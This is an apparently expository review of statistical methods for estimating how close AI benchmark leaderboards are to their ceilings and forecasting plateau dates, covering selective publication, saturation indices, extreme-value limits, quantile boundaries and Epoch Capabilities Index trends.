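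An analyst may be able to find such a snapshot without an archive. The paper that introduced a benchmark usually gives the scores of the best systems at the time, and some leaderboards keep old rows with their dates. A list of the three highest scores is less useful, because all three systems may be only a few weeks old.

If the decline is exponential, two snapshots are enough to determine λ. But we need at least a third to check that it is exponential and to detect whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

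### A case with 1,000 systems

Long constructs a larger example, with 1,000 systems and a fixed reporting convention, in which the same terminal-only record is compatible with two earlier histories. The time to come within 0.05 of the ceiling is 23.03 in one history and 75.13 in the other. Both figures use the same model of the terminal tail, so the difference does not come from fitting the final scores differently.

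The example is artificial. It proves that a final leaderboard can be this ambiguous, but not that real ones often are. Long claims only that a terminal top-k record "need not" identify the earlier timing, while repeated snapshots "can" constrain the path that the frontier took. Long's paper on testing describes the problem in terms of the whole probability distribution of the final record. Two histories can have the same distribution, not just happen to produce the same scores once, and still differ in the timing that matters for a decision.

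### What repeated snapshots leave open

A series of snapshots rules out many possible histories, but in Long's own tests the intervals for the plateau time were unreliable even with such a series. This is partly because scores can rise between snapshots for reasons other than better systems.

One such reason is a growing candidate pool, which raised the top score by 1.7 points in the earlier example of equally able systems. For some pools, no number of snapshots can separate this growth from progress. Suppose that, among high scores, the chance that one candidate scores above y is e^(−(y − a)/σ), where a sets the general level of the candidates and σ their spread. With n candidates, the expected number above y is

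n × e^(−(y − a)/σ) = e^(−(y − a − σ ln n)/σ).

When the pool is large, the top-k list depends on the level a and the pool size n only through the sum a + σ ln n. Doubling n every six months therefore produces the same top-k lists as every candidate improving by 0.69σ every six months.

The difference matters for a forecast because a rise caused by a growing pool will stop when the pool stops growing. Such a rise can still be real, since a larger pool can also raise the underlying frontier.

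A leaderboard's top score can jump when its operators change which models they display. For example, a leaderboard might accept only models with downloadable weights until June, when the best of them scores 74%. In July the operators admit proprietary models, and the top score rises to 83%. No system has improved, but a curve fitted through the two snapshots will show a nine-point gain in one month. The release dates may reveal the cause, since many of the newly listed models will be months old. The analyst can then fit the trend to the open-weight models alone or start a new series in July.

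Revisions to the benchmark can have the same effect. Suppose 40 of 400 questions have a wrong answer in the official key. A system that answers 90% of questions correctly, but is marked wrong on all 40, scores 81%. When the operators correct the key, its score rises to 90%. Its gap to 100% seems to have fallen from 19 points to 10. But a perfect system could score only 90% under the old key, so the real gap was 9 points before the correction and 10 after it, and the frontier has hardly moved.

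Running a few old systems on the new version of the test would show how much of the change in scores is due to the revision. Without this overlap, an analyst cannot tell whether the systems improved or the test got easier. Replacing old questions with harder ones can also hide real progress.

### The ceiling as a further unknown

The frontier gap depends on the ceiling, which an analyst seldom knows. If the frontier approaches its ceiling exponentially, the analyst can calculate the ceiling from the top scores in three equally spaced snapshots, but the result is very sensitive to noise. In the next table, the top score is 50% at launch and 70% at month 12, and only the score at month 24 varies.

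| Score at month 24 | Implied ceiling | Gap at month 24 | Gap falls to 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 83.3% | 5.3 points | month 25 |
| 80% | 90% | 10 points | month 36 |
| 82% | 100% | 18 points | month 54 |

On 400 questions, the same system could easily produce any of these three scores, yet the forecasts are more than two years apart.

Evidence other than the scores can help estimate the ceiling. If experts recheck 100 randomly chosen questions and find six with wrong answers in the key, the ceiling is about 94%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. This estimate is much more precise than the range in the table. It can still be wrong, for example if a system has learned the faulty answers from its training data and gets credit for repeating them.

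Ambiguous questions can lower the ceiling as well. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives an upper limit for any generative task from information theory:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output Y, and I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input X removes. Majumdar splits the shortfall, 1 − R*, into a part that more context would remove, as when a system looks up a missing fact, and a part that remains whatever the context, because the right answer depends on taste or on the reader. If this is right, a benchmark's ceiling may rise when testers start giving systems search tools.

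However, R* is not a percentage of correct answers, so it should not be used as C in the formula for the frontier gap. Suppose a benchmark repeats one ambiguous question, and the desired answer is A in 70% of cases and B in the rest. The input is always the same, so it removes no uncertainty about the answer and R* is zero. But a system that always answers A will score 70%.

### Estimating a limit from the highest scores

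Statisticians also use extreme-value theory to try to estimate an upper limit from the top results. *How much can a human being lift?* (2026) traces this approach in athletics to work by Einmahl and Magnus in 2008. It also cites a recent estimate that the men's 100-metre record is within hundredths of a second of its limit.

The usual estimate, given in *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026), is

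limit = u + β / |ξ|,

where u is a high threshold, β is the spread of the results above it, and ξ is the tail shape from the marathon likelihood, here negative. The paper warns that the estimate of ξ may be unstable in small samples. With a threshold of 75%, a spread of 4 points and a ξ of −0.2, the limit is 95%. If 50 systems score above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.11. Moving ξ by one standard error in each direction, and leaving the spread alone, gives limits of 88% and 119%. The second is impossible on a test that is marked out of 100.

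The method also breaks down if the analyst allows ξ to go below −1. The likelihood then grows without limit as the assumed ceiling approaches the highest observed score, so the estimated ceiling equals that score and the estimated frontier gap is zero on any data.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had trouble fitting a tail in a related problem. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, they looked for short instructions that improve a model's performance when added to its prompt, and wanted to know how good the best possible prompt would be. To rule out an undiscovered instruction with an unusually large effect, they fitted a Pareto model, a standard description of a tail, to the largest effects they had observed, but they report that the fit "degenerated". They relied instead on a curve that levels off as the number of instructions grows. It predicted performance eight instructions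 ahead with a median error of about 0.02. They acknowledge, though, that the curve assumes performance levels off and does not test whether it does.

Another part of their study handles this better. They measured how well one language model can convey a concept to another, for 1,270 concepts and 14 models, and plotted the results against the models' general capability. For each concept they fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, and kept the ceiling only if the curve fit better after a penalty for its extra parameter. They counted a concept as limited only if the whole 95% interval for its ceiling lay below a fixed threshold.

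By this standard, 884 concepts were still rising, 321 had reached the threshold and only 65 had a ceiling below it. The authors tested GPT-5.6, a far more capable model than the 14, and all 65 stayed below the threshold. This is good evidence for those ceilings, and an analyst could test an estimated benchmark ceiling the same way when a much stronger system appears. Individual classifications were less certain, because when the authors resampled their data, 163 of the concepts had less than a 60% chance of being placed in the same group.

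Another problem with applying extreme-value methods to leaderboards is that they estimate the limit of the population that produced the results, and AI systems change with every generation. The limit for today's sprinters may hold for a long time because sprinters' bodies change little from one decade to the next. But if current AI methods cannot get past 85% on a benchmark with a ceiling of 96%, a perfect extreme-value estimate would return 85%, and the next generation of systems could pass it.

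### A saturation index from one snapshot

Researchers already use a measure that needs only the final leaderboard. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* calls a benchmark saturated when its top systems are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the ceiling. It measures this with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s_1 − s_5) / SE

SE = √( [s_1(1 − s_1) + s_5(1 − s_5)] / √n )

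Here s_1 and s_5 are the highest and fifth-highest scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of questions. R measures the gap between the two scores relative to the noise in that gap. When the top five scores are close together, R is near 0 and the index is near 1.

Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which the authors call high, and 14 of these were at 0.9 or above, which they call very high. These counts depend heavily on the authors' decision to divide the variance by the square root of the number of questions, n, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. An ordinary standard error would divide it by n. On a test of 400 questions with top scores of 90% and 87%, their version gives an index of 0.92, which is very high, while dividing by n gives 0.17, which is low.

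In the paper's own check, switching to n left only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same one of five categories, although most of the others moved only to a neighbouring one. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. So the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also leaves out half of the definition, how close the top scores are to the ceiling. The authors have no independent estimate of the ceiling, so they use the highest observed score instead, which means the frontier gap is always zero. If the top score in the example were 30% and the second- through fifth-highest were all 27%, the index would rise to 0.96, even though the systems fail most of the questions. The authors call a cluster like this *stagnation* when the scores are not near the ceiling, and say that it is often hard to tell apart from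 saturation.

The index contains no information about speed either. The fast and slow histories end with the same leaderboard, so they have the same index. The study compares benchmarks of different ages and finds that 42.9% of those less than two years old are saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend is not statistically significant, and the study compares different benchmarks at one time rather than following each one through its life. The study also required reasonably current leaderboard data, which probably excluded some old benchmarks that developers had abandoned because they were saturated. If so, the real difference between old and new benchmarks is larger.

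The paper warns that snapshots of the top scores may miss how saturation develops, particularly on benchmarks with few or irregular results, and that the available results may be incomplete or selectively reported. Selection can push the index in either direction. A developer who fills the first five places with near-identical variants of one model will raise it. A developer who withholds a system far ahead of the rest will keep it high, while publishing that system would lower it.

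Majumdar nevertheless uses the index to look for ceilings below 100%. Mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks showed high saturation, yet most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar takes this as a sign that no system can do much better on them, since good writing is partly a matter of taste. That may well be true, but a single snapshot would look the same if better systems were possible and had not yet been built. A later system that scored well above the others would show that the old top score was not the ceiling.

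## Testing the model against one that sees only the final leaderboard

Recovering a leaderboard's old snapshots and modelling how the frontier moved between them is worth the work only if it improves the estimates. To test this, a researcher can fit a second model, called a *terminal-only baseline*, to the last snapshot alone and compare the two models' estimates on cases with known answers.

In 2026, Long compared a model that sees earlier leaderboard snapshots with a baseline that sees only the final leaderboard. The first model reconstructed the past better, but the baseline did just as well on a yes-or-no decision about timing. A similar model later failed several tests, including some on real leaderboards.

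### What makes the comparison fair

The baseline should differ from the full model only in lacking the earlier snapshots. Both models should use the same final snapshot, priors, assumed score distribution and selection rule, and both should estimate the same quantity.

If the two models differ in anything besides access to the earlier snapshots, the researcher cannot tell what caused the better result. Suppose the full model allows for selection and the baseline does not. In the earlier example with ten candidates and a top score of 70, allowing for selection lowered the leader's expected ability to 67.4, so the two models would disagree by 2.6 points even if the snapshots contained no information.

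The priors matter even more because the final leaderboard does not show how fast the gap is closing. If the gap is 10 points today, a baseline whose prior favours a decline of 6.7% a month predicts that it will reach 5 points in about 10 months. With a prior that favours 1.7% a month, the baseline predicts about 41 months. A researcher who gave the full model a well-chosen prior and the baseline a poor one would mostly be comparing priors.

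Real leaderboards can't be used to check the models' estimates, because nobody knows the true frontier behind them. The researcher therefore chooses a path for the frontier, generates systems with abilities at or below it, adds noise to their test scores, and applies a selection rule to produce the published snapshots. Each model then estimates the path from the snapshots it is allowed to use.

Both models should get the same simulated histories. Some histories are much easier than others, so a model given an easier set could win for that reason alone. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, especially emphasizes paired tests of this kind.

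### Five ways to score an estimate

A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. The table below uses the fast history from the previous section, with a near-plateau threshold of 5 points. The baseline uses only the month-24 leaderboard, and its best estimate happens to be the slow history. The repeated-snapshot model also uses the month-12 leaderboard, from which it estimates a gap of 21 points, while the true gap is 22.4.

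| | Truth | Terminal-only baseline | Repeated-snapshot model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at launch | 50.0 points | 15.0 | 44.1 |
| Gap at month 12 | 22.4 points | 12.2 | 21.0 |
| Gap at month 24 (latest) | 10.0 points | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Time to near-plateau, T_g | month 34.3 | month 65.0 | month 35.2 |
| Near-plateau by month 36? | yes | no | yes |
| Near-plateau by month 30? | no | no | no |

The *latest-gap error* is the difference between the estimated and true gap at the last snapshot. It is zero for both models here. The *T_g error* is about 31 months for the baseline and one month for the other model. This error is defined only when T_g is finite, which excludes paths where the gap never falls below the threshold.

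The *path error* averages the errors over the whole history. For the three dates in the table, it is

path error = (1/3) × Σ |estimated gap − true gap|,

which gives 15.0 points for the baseline and 2.4 for the repeated-snapshot model. Researchers may square the differences instead, which penalises large errors more heavily.

Checking the coverage of a model's intervals requires many simulated histories. If a model gives an 80% interval for T_g in each of 25 histories, about 20 of the intervals should contain the true value. Chance alone could easily make that 17 or 23, so 25 histories are enough to detect only large coverage failures.

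The last measure is whether the model leads to the right decision. A *horizon decision* is a yes-or-no choice about timing, such as whether to start building a harder benchmark now because this one will be nearly solved by month 36. The two possible mistakes seldom cost the same. Suppose that starting too late costs five times as much as starting too early. If *p* is the probability that the plateau arrives by the horizon, the expected cost of waiting is 5*p* and the expected cost of starting is 1 − *p*. It is better to start whenever

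5*p* > 1 − *p*,

or whenever *p* is above one in six.

The decision is a coarse measure of a model's accuracy. A model that gives the plateau a 30% chance and one that gives it a 95% chance both lead to the decision to start. If the plateau arrives, both receive the full score, although the second model's forecast was much better.

### The 25 simulated histories

In the paper that defines T_g, Long simulated 25 histories with heavy selection. The dynamic model estimated the latest gap and finite values of T_g better than "reduced baselines", presumably versions of the model with parts removed. Its estimates of the latest gap also remained good when the simulated conditions changed. But it recovered the full path poorly, and its uncertainty intervals were unreliable.

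A model can estimate T_g better than the baselines and still get the path wrong, because T_g depends only on when the gap crosses one threshold. In the table above, an error of 6 points at launch goes with an error of only one month in T_g. Reducing the average T_g error from the baselines' 20 months to 12 would be a real improvement, but a 12-month error might still be too large for someone planning a new benchmark.

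The number of histories is also small. If two models were equally good, each would have about a one-in-nine chance of winning at least 16 of 25 independent comparisons. With 25 histories, only a large and consistent advantage would be convincing.

The unreliable intervals are a more serious problem than they may appear, because missing information alone cannot explain them. If a researcher draws the true paths from the model's prior, generates the snapshots by the model's rules and computes the posterior correctly, the 80% intervals will contain the truth 80% of the time on average. This holds even if the snapshots are useless, because the posterior then equals the prior, and 80% of the paths fall inside the prior's 80% interval. Missing information should therefore widen the intervals without changing how often, on average, they contain the truth.

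When coverage is poor, the simulated leaderboards may have broken some of the model's assumptions, or the software may have approximated the posterior badly. Coverage can also fail if the researcher counts only some of the histories, such as those in which T_g is finite, because the guarantee applies only to the whole set. Long's abstract does not identify the cause. The right repair depends on it, because a bad approximation needs better computation, while a broken assumption needs a different model.

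### 219 correct decisions out of 225

In the paper on testing, Long reports that the repeated-snapshot model made the correct horizon decision for 219 of 225 fitted records, or 97.3%. If the records were independent, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy would run from about 94% to 99%.

We can't yet tell from this count whether the earlier snapshots helped. If the near-plateau came after the horizon in 215 of the records, a rule that always answered "not yet" would be right 215 times without using any scores. The count also leaves out the costs above, under which six mistakes could total between 6 and 30 units, depending on how many were late starts.

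In the full matched comparison, the model that sees only the final leaderboard tied with the repeated-snapshot model on the horizon decision. The result of 219 out of 225 should therefore be reported alongside that baseline.

This tie counts against the practical claim that evaluators need old snapshots to make decisions of this kind, since in these simulations they could have decided equally well using the final leaderboard. It does not refute the argument that the final leaderboard does not determine the timing, because two histories with different timing can lead to the same decision. In the table above, both models correctly predict that the near-plateau will not come by month 30, even though the baseline's T_g is wrong by 31 months. The fast and slow histories give different answers only for horizons between month 34 and month 65. If most of the horizons in a study fall outside that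 range, the two models will usually agree.

The shared prior may also have helped the baseline. Suppose all the simulated gaps shrink by about 4% a month and the prior is centred on that rate. The baseline can then correctly forecast that a final gap of 10 points will shrink to 5 in about 17 months. It doesn't need earlier snapshots because the researcher has effectively supplied the true rate, which nobody can do for a real leaderboard. Giving both models the same prior is still the right design, but it would be useful to repeat the comparison with a prior that is wrong for both, since only the full model could use earlier snapshots to correct the error.

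It also matters whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on six of 225 records. If both are wrong on the same six, the earlier snapshots changed no decisions. If they share no mistakes, they disagree on 12 records, and the earlier snapshots helped on six and hurt on six. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then √12/225, or about 1.5 percentage points, so one model could really be up to 3 points better than the other.

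Williams recommends Bayesian comparisons because of the well-known problems with significance tests. For a tie, a significance test would show only that no difference was found. A Bayesian analysis of the 12 disagreements, with a flat prior, would be more useful because it would put the probability that the two models are within 2 points of each other at roughly 80%.

### Lower path loss in 374 records

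In a separate analysis of 374 fitted records in the same paper, the repeated-snapshot model did substantially better on the frontier path than the model that sees only the final leaderboard. Long says coverage for the plateau time remained weak, however.

The repeated-snapshot model's more accurate path is evidence that it can extract information from old snapshots, even when they show only the top few systems. But some improvement is expected, because it has scores from the earlier dates, while a terminal-only model has to estimate the frontier at those dates without them. In the invented example, the launch date alone accounts for 35 of the terminal-only baseline's 45 points of total error.

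This result is more useful for learning how quickly AI systems improved on a benchmark than for planning for next year. Early dates contribute heavily to the path error but may have little influence on T_g if progress has since changed speed. A fairer test of forecasting would measure the error only after the last snapshot, or give more weight to recent dates.

### The real leaderboards

Simulated leaderboards follow whatever rules the researcher writes. Long also used archives of real leaderboards in the June 2026 paper. The main evidence came from LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard v2. LMArena served as a "preference stress test", and the agent benchmarks GAIA and tau-bench served as limited pilots.

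LiveBench scores answers against a fixed key, without human or AI judges. To counter leaks into training data, its operators replace about a sixth of the questions each month, according to *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims. Two snapshots six months apart may have almost no questions in common. If the new questions in one month are 12 points harder than the ones they replace, an unchanged system's score falls by 2 points. A model that treats this drop as movement of the frontier will misestimate how fast the frontier is moving.

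The Open LLM Leaderboard v2 has a more consistent record because it ran thousands of models with downloadable weights through the same six benchmarks until it closed in March 2025. Its history provides little information about proprietary models, and any flat stretch after that date is due only to the closure.

LMArena's ratings come from the head-to-head votes described earlier. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, rather than performance on long tasks with real consequences. An Arena rating also has no maximum, so an analyst has to invent a ceiling before estimating the frontier gap, for example by asking when the best model will beat a fixed opponent 95% of the time.

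GAIA asks AI assistants questions that require web searches and other tools, and tau-bench has an agent handle simulated customer-service conversations. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) documents four errors in the software that runs such tests, each large enough to change public rankings. Three were on tau-bench or its successor. All four arose while the tests were running or in the handling of the results, so checking the benchmark's design would not have revealed them. On a 50-task test, grading three tasks wrongly moves a score by 6 points. The operators of tau2-bench published the leaderboard from before and after one regrading, so an analyst could separate the effect of the correction from progress.

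### Four failed tests

Long reports that the candidate selection-aware model failed on synthetic recovery, prediction of the objective archives, preference transfer and calibration.

*Synthetic recovery* means estimating the truth correctly on simulated data. This is usually the easiest of the four, because the researcher controls the simulation and can make it match the model. If a model cannot recover a frontier that the researcher set, its estimate for a real leaderboard deserves little trust, even if it looks plausible.

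*Archive prediction* uses real data, here from leaderboards with objectively marked answers. The usual procedure is to fit the model to earlier snapshots and predict later ones. This test can check only published scores. A model might fail because the operators replaced questions, even if it estimated the underlying frontier well. It might also pass while being wrong about systems whose scores nobody published. Still, a model meant to explain how the published record arose should at least be able to predict it.

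The *preference transfer* test checks whether what works for scores based on marked answers also works for scores based on human votes. Failure is less damaging on this test because the two kinds of score are so different. It would limit the model to leaderboards based on marked answers, which would be acceptable if the model worked on those.

The calibration failure matches the weak intervals in the other two papers. The most consistent result across all three is that the models estimate the uncertainty about timing poorly.

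Long judged the results against "fixed audit gates", which are pass marks that stay the same whatever the results. A gate might require, for instance, that 80% intervals contain the truth in 75% to 85% of cases. The stronger claims about the model failed these gates. The method of rebuilding old leaderboards and the constructed example of two histories with the same ending still stand, since neither requires the model to work.

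Researchers have an incentive to leave out failures of their own model, so these negative results are probably more trustworthy than the positive ones. The evidence for both sets of results is thin, though, because it comes from one author and no independent group appears to have replicated it. Long's website lists the June paper under two workshops of ICML, a machine-learning conference. One is probably the workshop on hypothesis testing, for which ICML (2026) invited papers of four or eight pages, which leaves little room to describe the simulations in full.

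### Do the papers contradict each other?

One paper reports that a dynamic model recovered the latest gap and T_g better in simulations. Another reports that a selection-aware model failed synthetic recovery. The abstracts do not explain the difference, but both could be true.

The first paper compares the model with weaker baselines, whereas the second appears to hold it to a fixed standard. A model that reduces the T_g error from 20 months to 12 would beat the baseline but fail a gate set at 6 months. The papers may also define recovery differently. The first reports success on the latest gap and on T_g but weak recovery of the full path, so the same model would fail a gate that required the full path. They may also have used different versions of the model or different simulations.

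The first two explanations seem most likely, since the more favourable paper already reports the weaknesses that a strict gate would catch. In any case, the improvement over baselines does not prove that the model recovers the frontier accurately.

### A simpler rival: quantile boundaries

An analyst can avoid modelling hidden systems by estimating a score that nearly all the visible ones fall below. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use about 5,000 existing results, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, to estimate the score that 98% of models do not exceed at each level of training compute. They use this score instead of the maximum because outliers are common.

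Their boundary is an S-shaped curve,

q(z) = y_0 + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz)),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the number of calculations used to train the base model. The curve starts at a floor y_0 and levels off at y_0 + L. β, which cannot be negative, controls how steeply it rises.

To fit the curve, they use a smoothed version of the pinball loss. A model that scores one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the loss, and one that scores a point below adds 0.02. Raising the curve by a point therefore lowers the loss by 0.98 for every model above it and raises the loss by 0.02 for every model below it. These changes cancel when there are 2 models above the curve for every 98 below, which is the definition of the 98% boundary.

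The researchers divided the models into four periods, from before July 2024 to March 2025. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next, using three pairs of periods. The calibration error in the table is the average distance between 98% and the actual share of models with similar compute that scored at or below the boundary.

| Boundary | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period | Pinball loss, next period (× 1,000) |
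|---|---|---|---|
| One constant for all models | 4.1 points | 3.6 points | 6.23 |
| A constant for each compute range | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5.00 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.92 |
| S-shaped curve | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.93 |

The first row, like Long's terminal-only baseline, shows what a forecaster could achieve without the extra information, which here is compute. The S-shaped curve beats it in the next period on both measures, and the more flexible curve adds almost no further improvement.

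A coverage error of 2.2 points is large when only 2% of models are supposed to exceed the boundary. On four of the six benchmarks the error stayed within 2 points, which allows anything from no models above the boundary to twice as many as intended. That is accurate enough for a rough guide to what a given amount of compute can achieve, but not for interpreting a new record that beats the old one by one point.

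The boundary moved most on MATH Lvl 5, which contains hard competition problems. In the earliest comparison, more new models than expected scored above the old curve, as they did to a lesser extent on the instruction-following test IFEval. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 10^24 training operations could achieve 54% on MATH Lvl 5. But in a separate analysis by model size and date, their boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rises from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model of that size trained on 13 trillion tokens would use about 10^24 operations. The two estimates come from different curves, but the gap between them suggests how quickly a mathematics boundary can become outdated.

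### Boundaries and unpublished systems

To test for selection directly, the researchers also evaluated about 2,400 open-weight models that were released between April 2024 and March 2026 but were missing from the leaderboard. The old boundary generally remained above the best of them, again with exceptions mainly on MATH Lvl 5, so the leaderboard had mostly not left out exceptionally strong open models. The test doesn't cover models whose developers keep the weights private, which include many of the strongest systems.

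A quantile is also less sensitive than a top score to the number of candidate systems. In the earlier example of equal systems tested on 500 questions, increasing the pool from 100 to 1,000 systems raised the expected top score from 4.5 to 5.8 points above the true ability. Noise would also inflate the 98% boundary, but by about 3.7 points in both cases.

The method needs the whole table, however. If a leaderboard shows only its ten highest scores, an analyst who doesn't know how many systems there are cannot tell which score marks the top 2%. The boundary also relates scores to compute rather than to dates, so predicting T_g would require a separate forecast of how much compute developers will use. Zhang and colleagues checked the boundary against the next period only at levels of compute that the earlier period already covered. A forecast of the frontier usually has to go beyond that range,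 because the next leading system may well use more compute than any before it.

The boundaries have passed a modest test on real data, while Long's candidate model failed its own test on archives that include the same leaderboard. The boundaries are therefore the safer choice for predicting public scores of open-weight models, but not necessarily for estimating the underlying frontier, which is harder to do and which they were never designed for.

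The Open LLM Leaderboard v2 would allow a direct comparison because it published far more than its top few results. A researcher could hide all but the ten highest scores at each date, fit the selection-aware model to the remaining scores, and compare its estimates with the hidden ones. Xu and colleagues could check their correction by holding back half of each benchmark's tasks, but that doesn't test assumptions about missing systems. Holding back whole systems would test those assumptions, at least for systems that are missing because they scored too low to make the list.

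## What selection does to a forecast date, and how to report it

An analyst forecasts when AI systems will reach a given score by dividing the number of points still to gain by the rate at which scores are rising. Selective publication can bias both numbers. A one-point error in the estimated frontier score may shift the forecast date by less than a month or by most of a year, depending mainly on that rate.

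### From points to days

Suppose the underlying frontier rises in a straight line at *s* points a year, and the published frontier is always *b* points above it. The two lines have the same slope, so the published one reaches any target earlier, by

date error = *b* / *s* years.

At 14 points a year, one point of inflation makes the forecast 26 days too early. If the published frontier is too low, *b* is negative and the forecast is too late.

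A bias that changes over time also distorts the slope. Suppose the published frontier has risen by 14 points a year for two years, while its inflation has grown steadily from zero to one point. The underlying frontier has therefore risen by 13.5 points a year. A target 28 points above today's published frontier looks 2.00 years away, but the underlying frontier must rise 29 points at the slower rate, which takes 2.15 years. The forecast is 54 days too early, about twice the error from a constant one-point inflation, and the error would be larger for a more distant target.

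Withheld models push the date the other way. If developers keep every new model private for three months, the best existing systems already score what the best public ones will score in three months, which is 3.5 points higher at the current rate. A date forecast from public results is then three months late for existing systems as a whole. If the delay has instead grown from one month to three over the past two years, the published trend is also too flat. In that case, the underlying frontier has been rising by 15.3 points a year and will reach the same target in about 19 months, not 24.

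These examples use a fast-moving scale. Near a benchmark's ceiling, where the top score may gain only 2 points a year, the 0.9 points of inflation that Xu and colleagues estimated for SWE-bench Verified would shift the date by more than five months. A straight line is a poor description of progress there, however. If the gap halves every year and the analyst knows the ceiling, the forecast is too early by

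log₂(1 + *b*/*g*) years,

where *g* is the published gap. The same 0.9 points matter more as the gap closes:

| Published gap to the ceiling | Error in the date |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 1.0 month |
| 3 points | 4.5 months |
| 1 point | 11 months |

### How Epoch fits its frontier

The figure of 14 points a year comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. It has no maximum score, so it has no frontier gap or T_g. A forecast on this scale has to use a specific level instead, such as 180.

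Epoch AI fits one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models. Each line includes only models that had the highest score in their group when they came out. The line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year and is based on 13 models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line for the others rises 6 points a year and is based on 10 models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

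The fit uses only record-setting models, so it has the two weaknesses described earlier. One is the winner's curse, since a lucky score helps a model get into the fit. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard error of about 2 points, and three other models scored within 1.5 points of it. If all four were equally good and their errors were independent, the top score would be about 2 points too high on average. The errors are partly shared, so the real bias is probably smaller, and one point is a reasonable illustration rather than an estimate.

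The other weakness is that the fit leaves out periods without a new record. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and no model in the table had beaten it by mid-August, when the fitted line had reached 164.5. A likelihood that treated those nine weeks as evidence would have put the line somewhat lower. The lull had ended by 17 November, with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

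Scores on the index also change after publication. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that it estimates all the scores together, so new results can move the score of a model whose own data are unchanged. In an earlier edition of the table, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0, 1.5 points lower than in September. Someone who compared the two editions would see 39 days of progress by a single model. Epoch AI has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, on 4 November, so the slope may be different when it next fits the trend.

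### What the prediction interval covers

For 12 November 2026, the trend in Epoch AI's analysis predicts a score of 168.0 for the next record-setting model, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. The interval comes from 500 resampled versions of the index. Each version gives slightly different scores and therefore a slightly different line, with intercept *a*, slope *b* and typical scatter *s* around it. The probability that the next record at time *t* is at most *x* is the average over the 500 lines:

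F(*x* | *t*) = (1/500) × Σ F_ν((*x* − *a* − *bt*) / *s*)

F_ν is the Student-*t* distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The interval allows for noise in the scores and for the scatter of models around the line. As printed, the formula doesn't separately account for the uncertainty from fitting each line to only a dozen or so models. Including that uncertainty would make the scatter part of the interval about a quarter wider by January 2027.

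In the same band, the upper limit reaches 166 in May 2026, the central line in late September and the lower limit in late December, which gives a rough range of about seven months. One point of inflation changes the date little by comparison, but a three-month delay before release is nearly half the range.

The interval doesn't include either error, because resampling the index can't add a model that nobody outside the developer has tested, and it repeats any inflation in the published scores. The fit wouldn't reveal a growing bias either. Judging by the scatter of the 13 published scores, the slope has a standard error of about 0.6 points a year, so the half-point error in the earlier example would be too small to detect.

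Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only their best results, so it runs many tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which publish scores however they turn out. It also accepts only scores between 0 and 1, which excludes Arena-style ratings and the private testing behind them. These are good defences against selective reporting, but they don't account for models that developers have not released.

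The index itself may add a little selection. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent rebuild, the published index gives each model a single value based on its best score on each benchmark. A model tested at five reasoning settings has more chances of a lucky score than one tested at a single setting. If testers have tried more settings on recent models, luck inflates those models' values more and the slope is slightly too steep.

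The database also includes some models that existed before the public could use them. Epoch AI dates OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 by publication and 16 April 2025 by release, a difference of 117 days. The best released model in December was o1, which scored 4.4 points below o3. If the December version of o3 was already as capable as the one OpenAI released, which is uncertain, the published frontier was 4.4 points too low as an estimate of the frontier across all existing systems. The same table lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system, AI co-mathematician, without an index score, probably because it had results on fewer than the four benchmarks the index requires.

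### Reporting a date

Forecasters should first specify the event and which systems it applies to. "AI reaches 180 on the index" could refer to the best released model or the best model in any laboratory, and if models are released after a three-month delay, these dates are three months apart. Forecasters should also state the edition of the index, the allowed configurations and, for a benchmark with a ceiling, the threshold that defines T_g.

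A forecast should report the naive, terminal-only and selection-aware estimates side by side, as shown here for the example in which one point of inflation built up over two years. The terminal-only estimate needs a prior for its slope, and the range between Epoch's two trends is a plausible choice.

| Estimate | Frontier today | Points a year | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | as published | 14 | 24.0 months |
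| Terminal-only | 1 point lower | 6 to 14 | 24.9 to 58.0 months |
| Selection-aware, with earlier snapshots | 1 point lower | 13.5 | 25.8 months |

Comparing the first and last rows shows that selection matters little here, and comparing the last two shows that most of what the analyst knows about the date comes from the old snapshots. A report that gave only 25.8 months would omit both facts. Each estimate also needs an interval and the coverage the model achieved on simulated histories, because Long's intervals for the plateau time proved unreliable.

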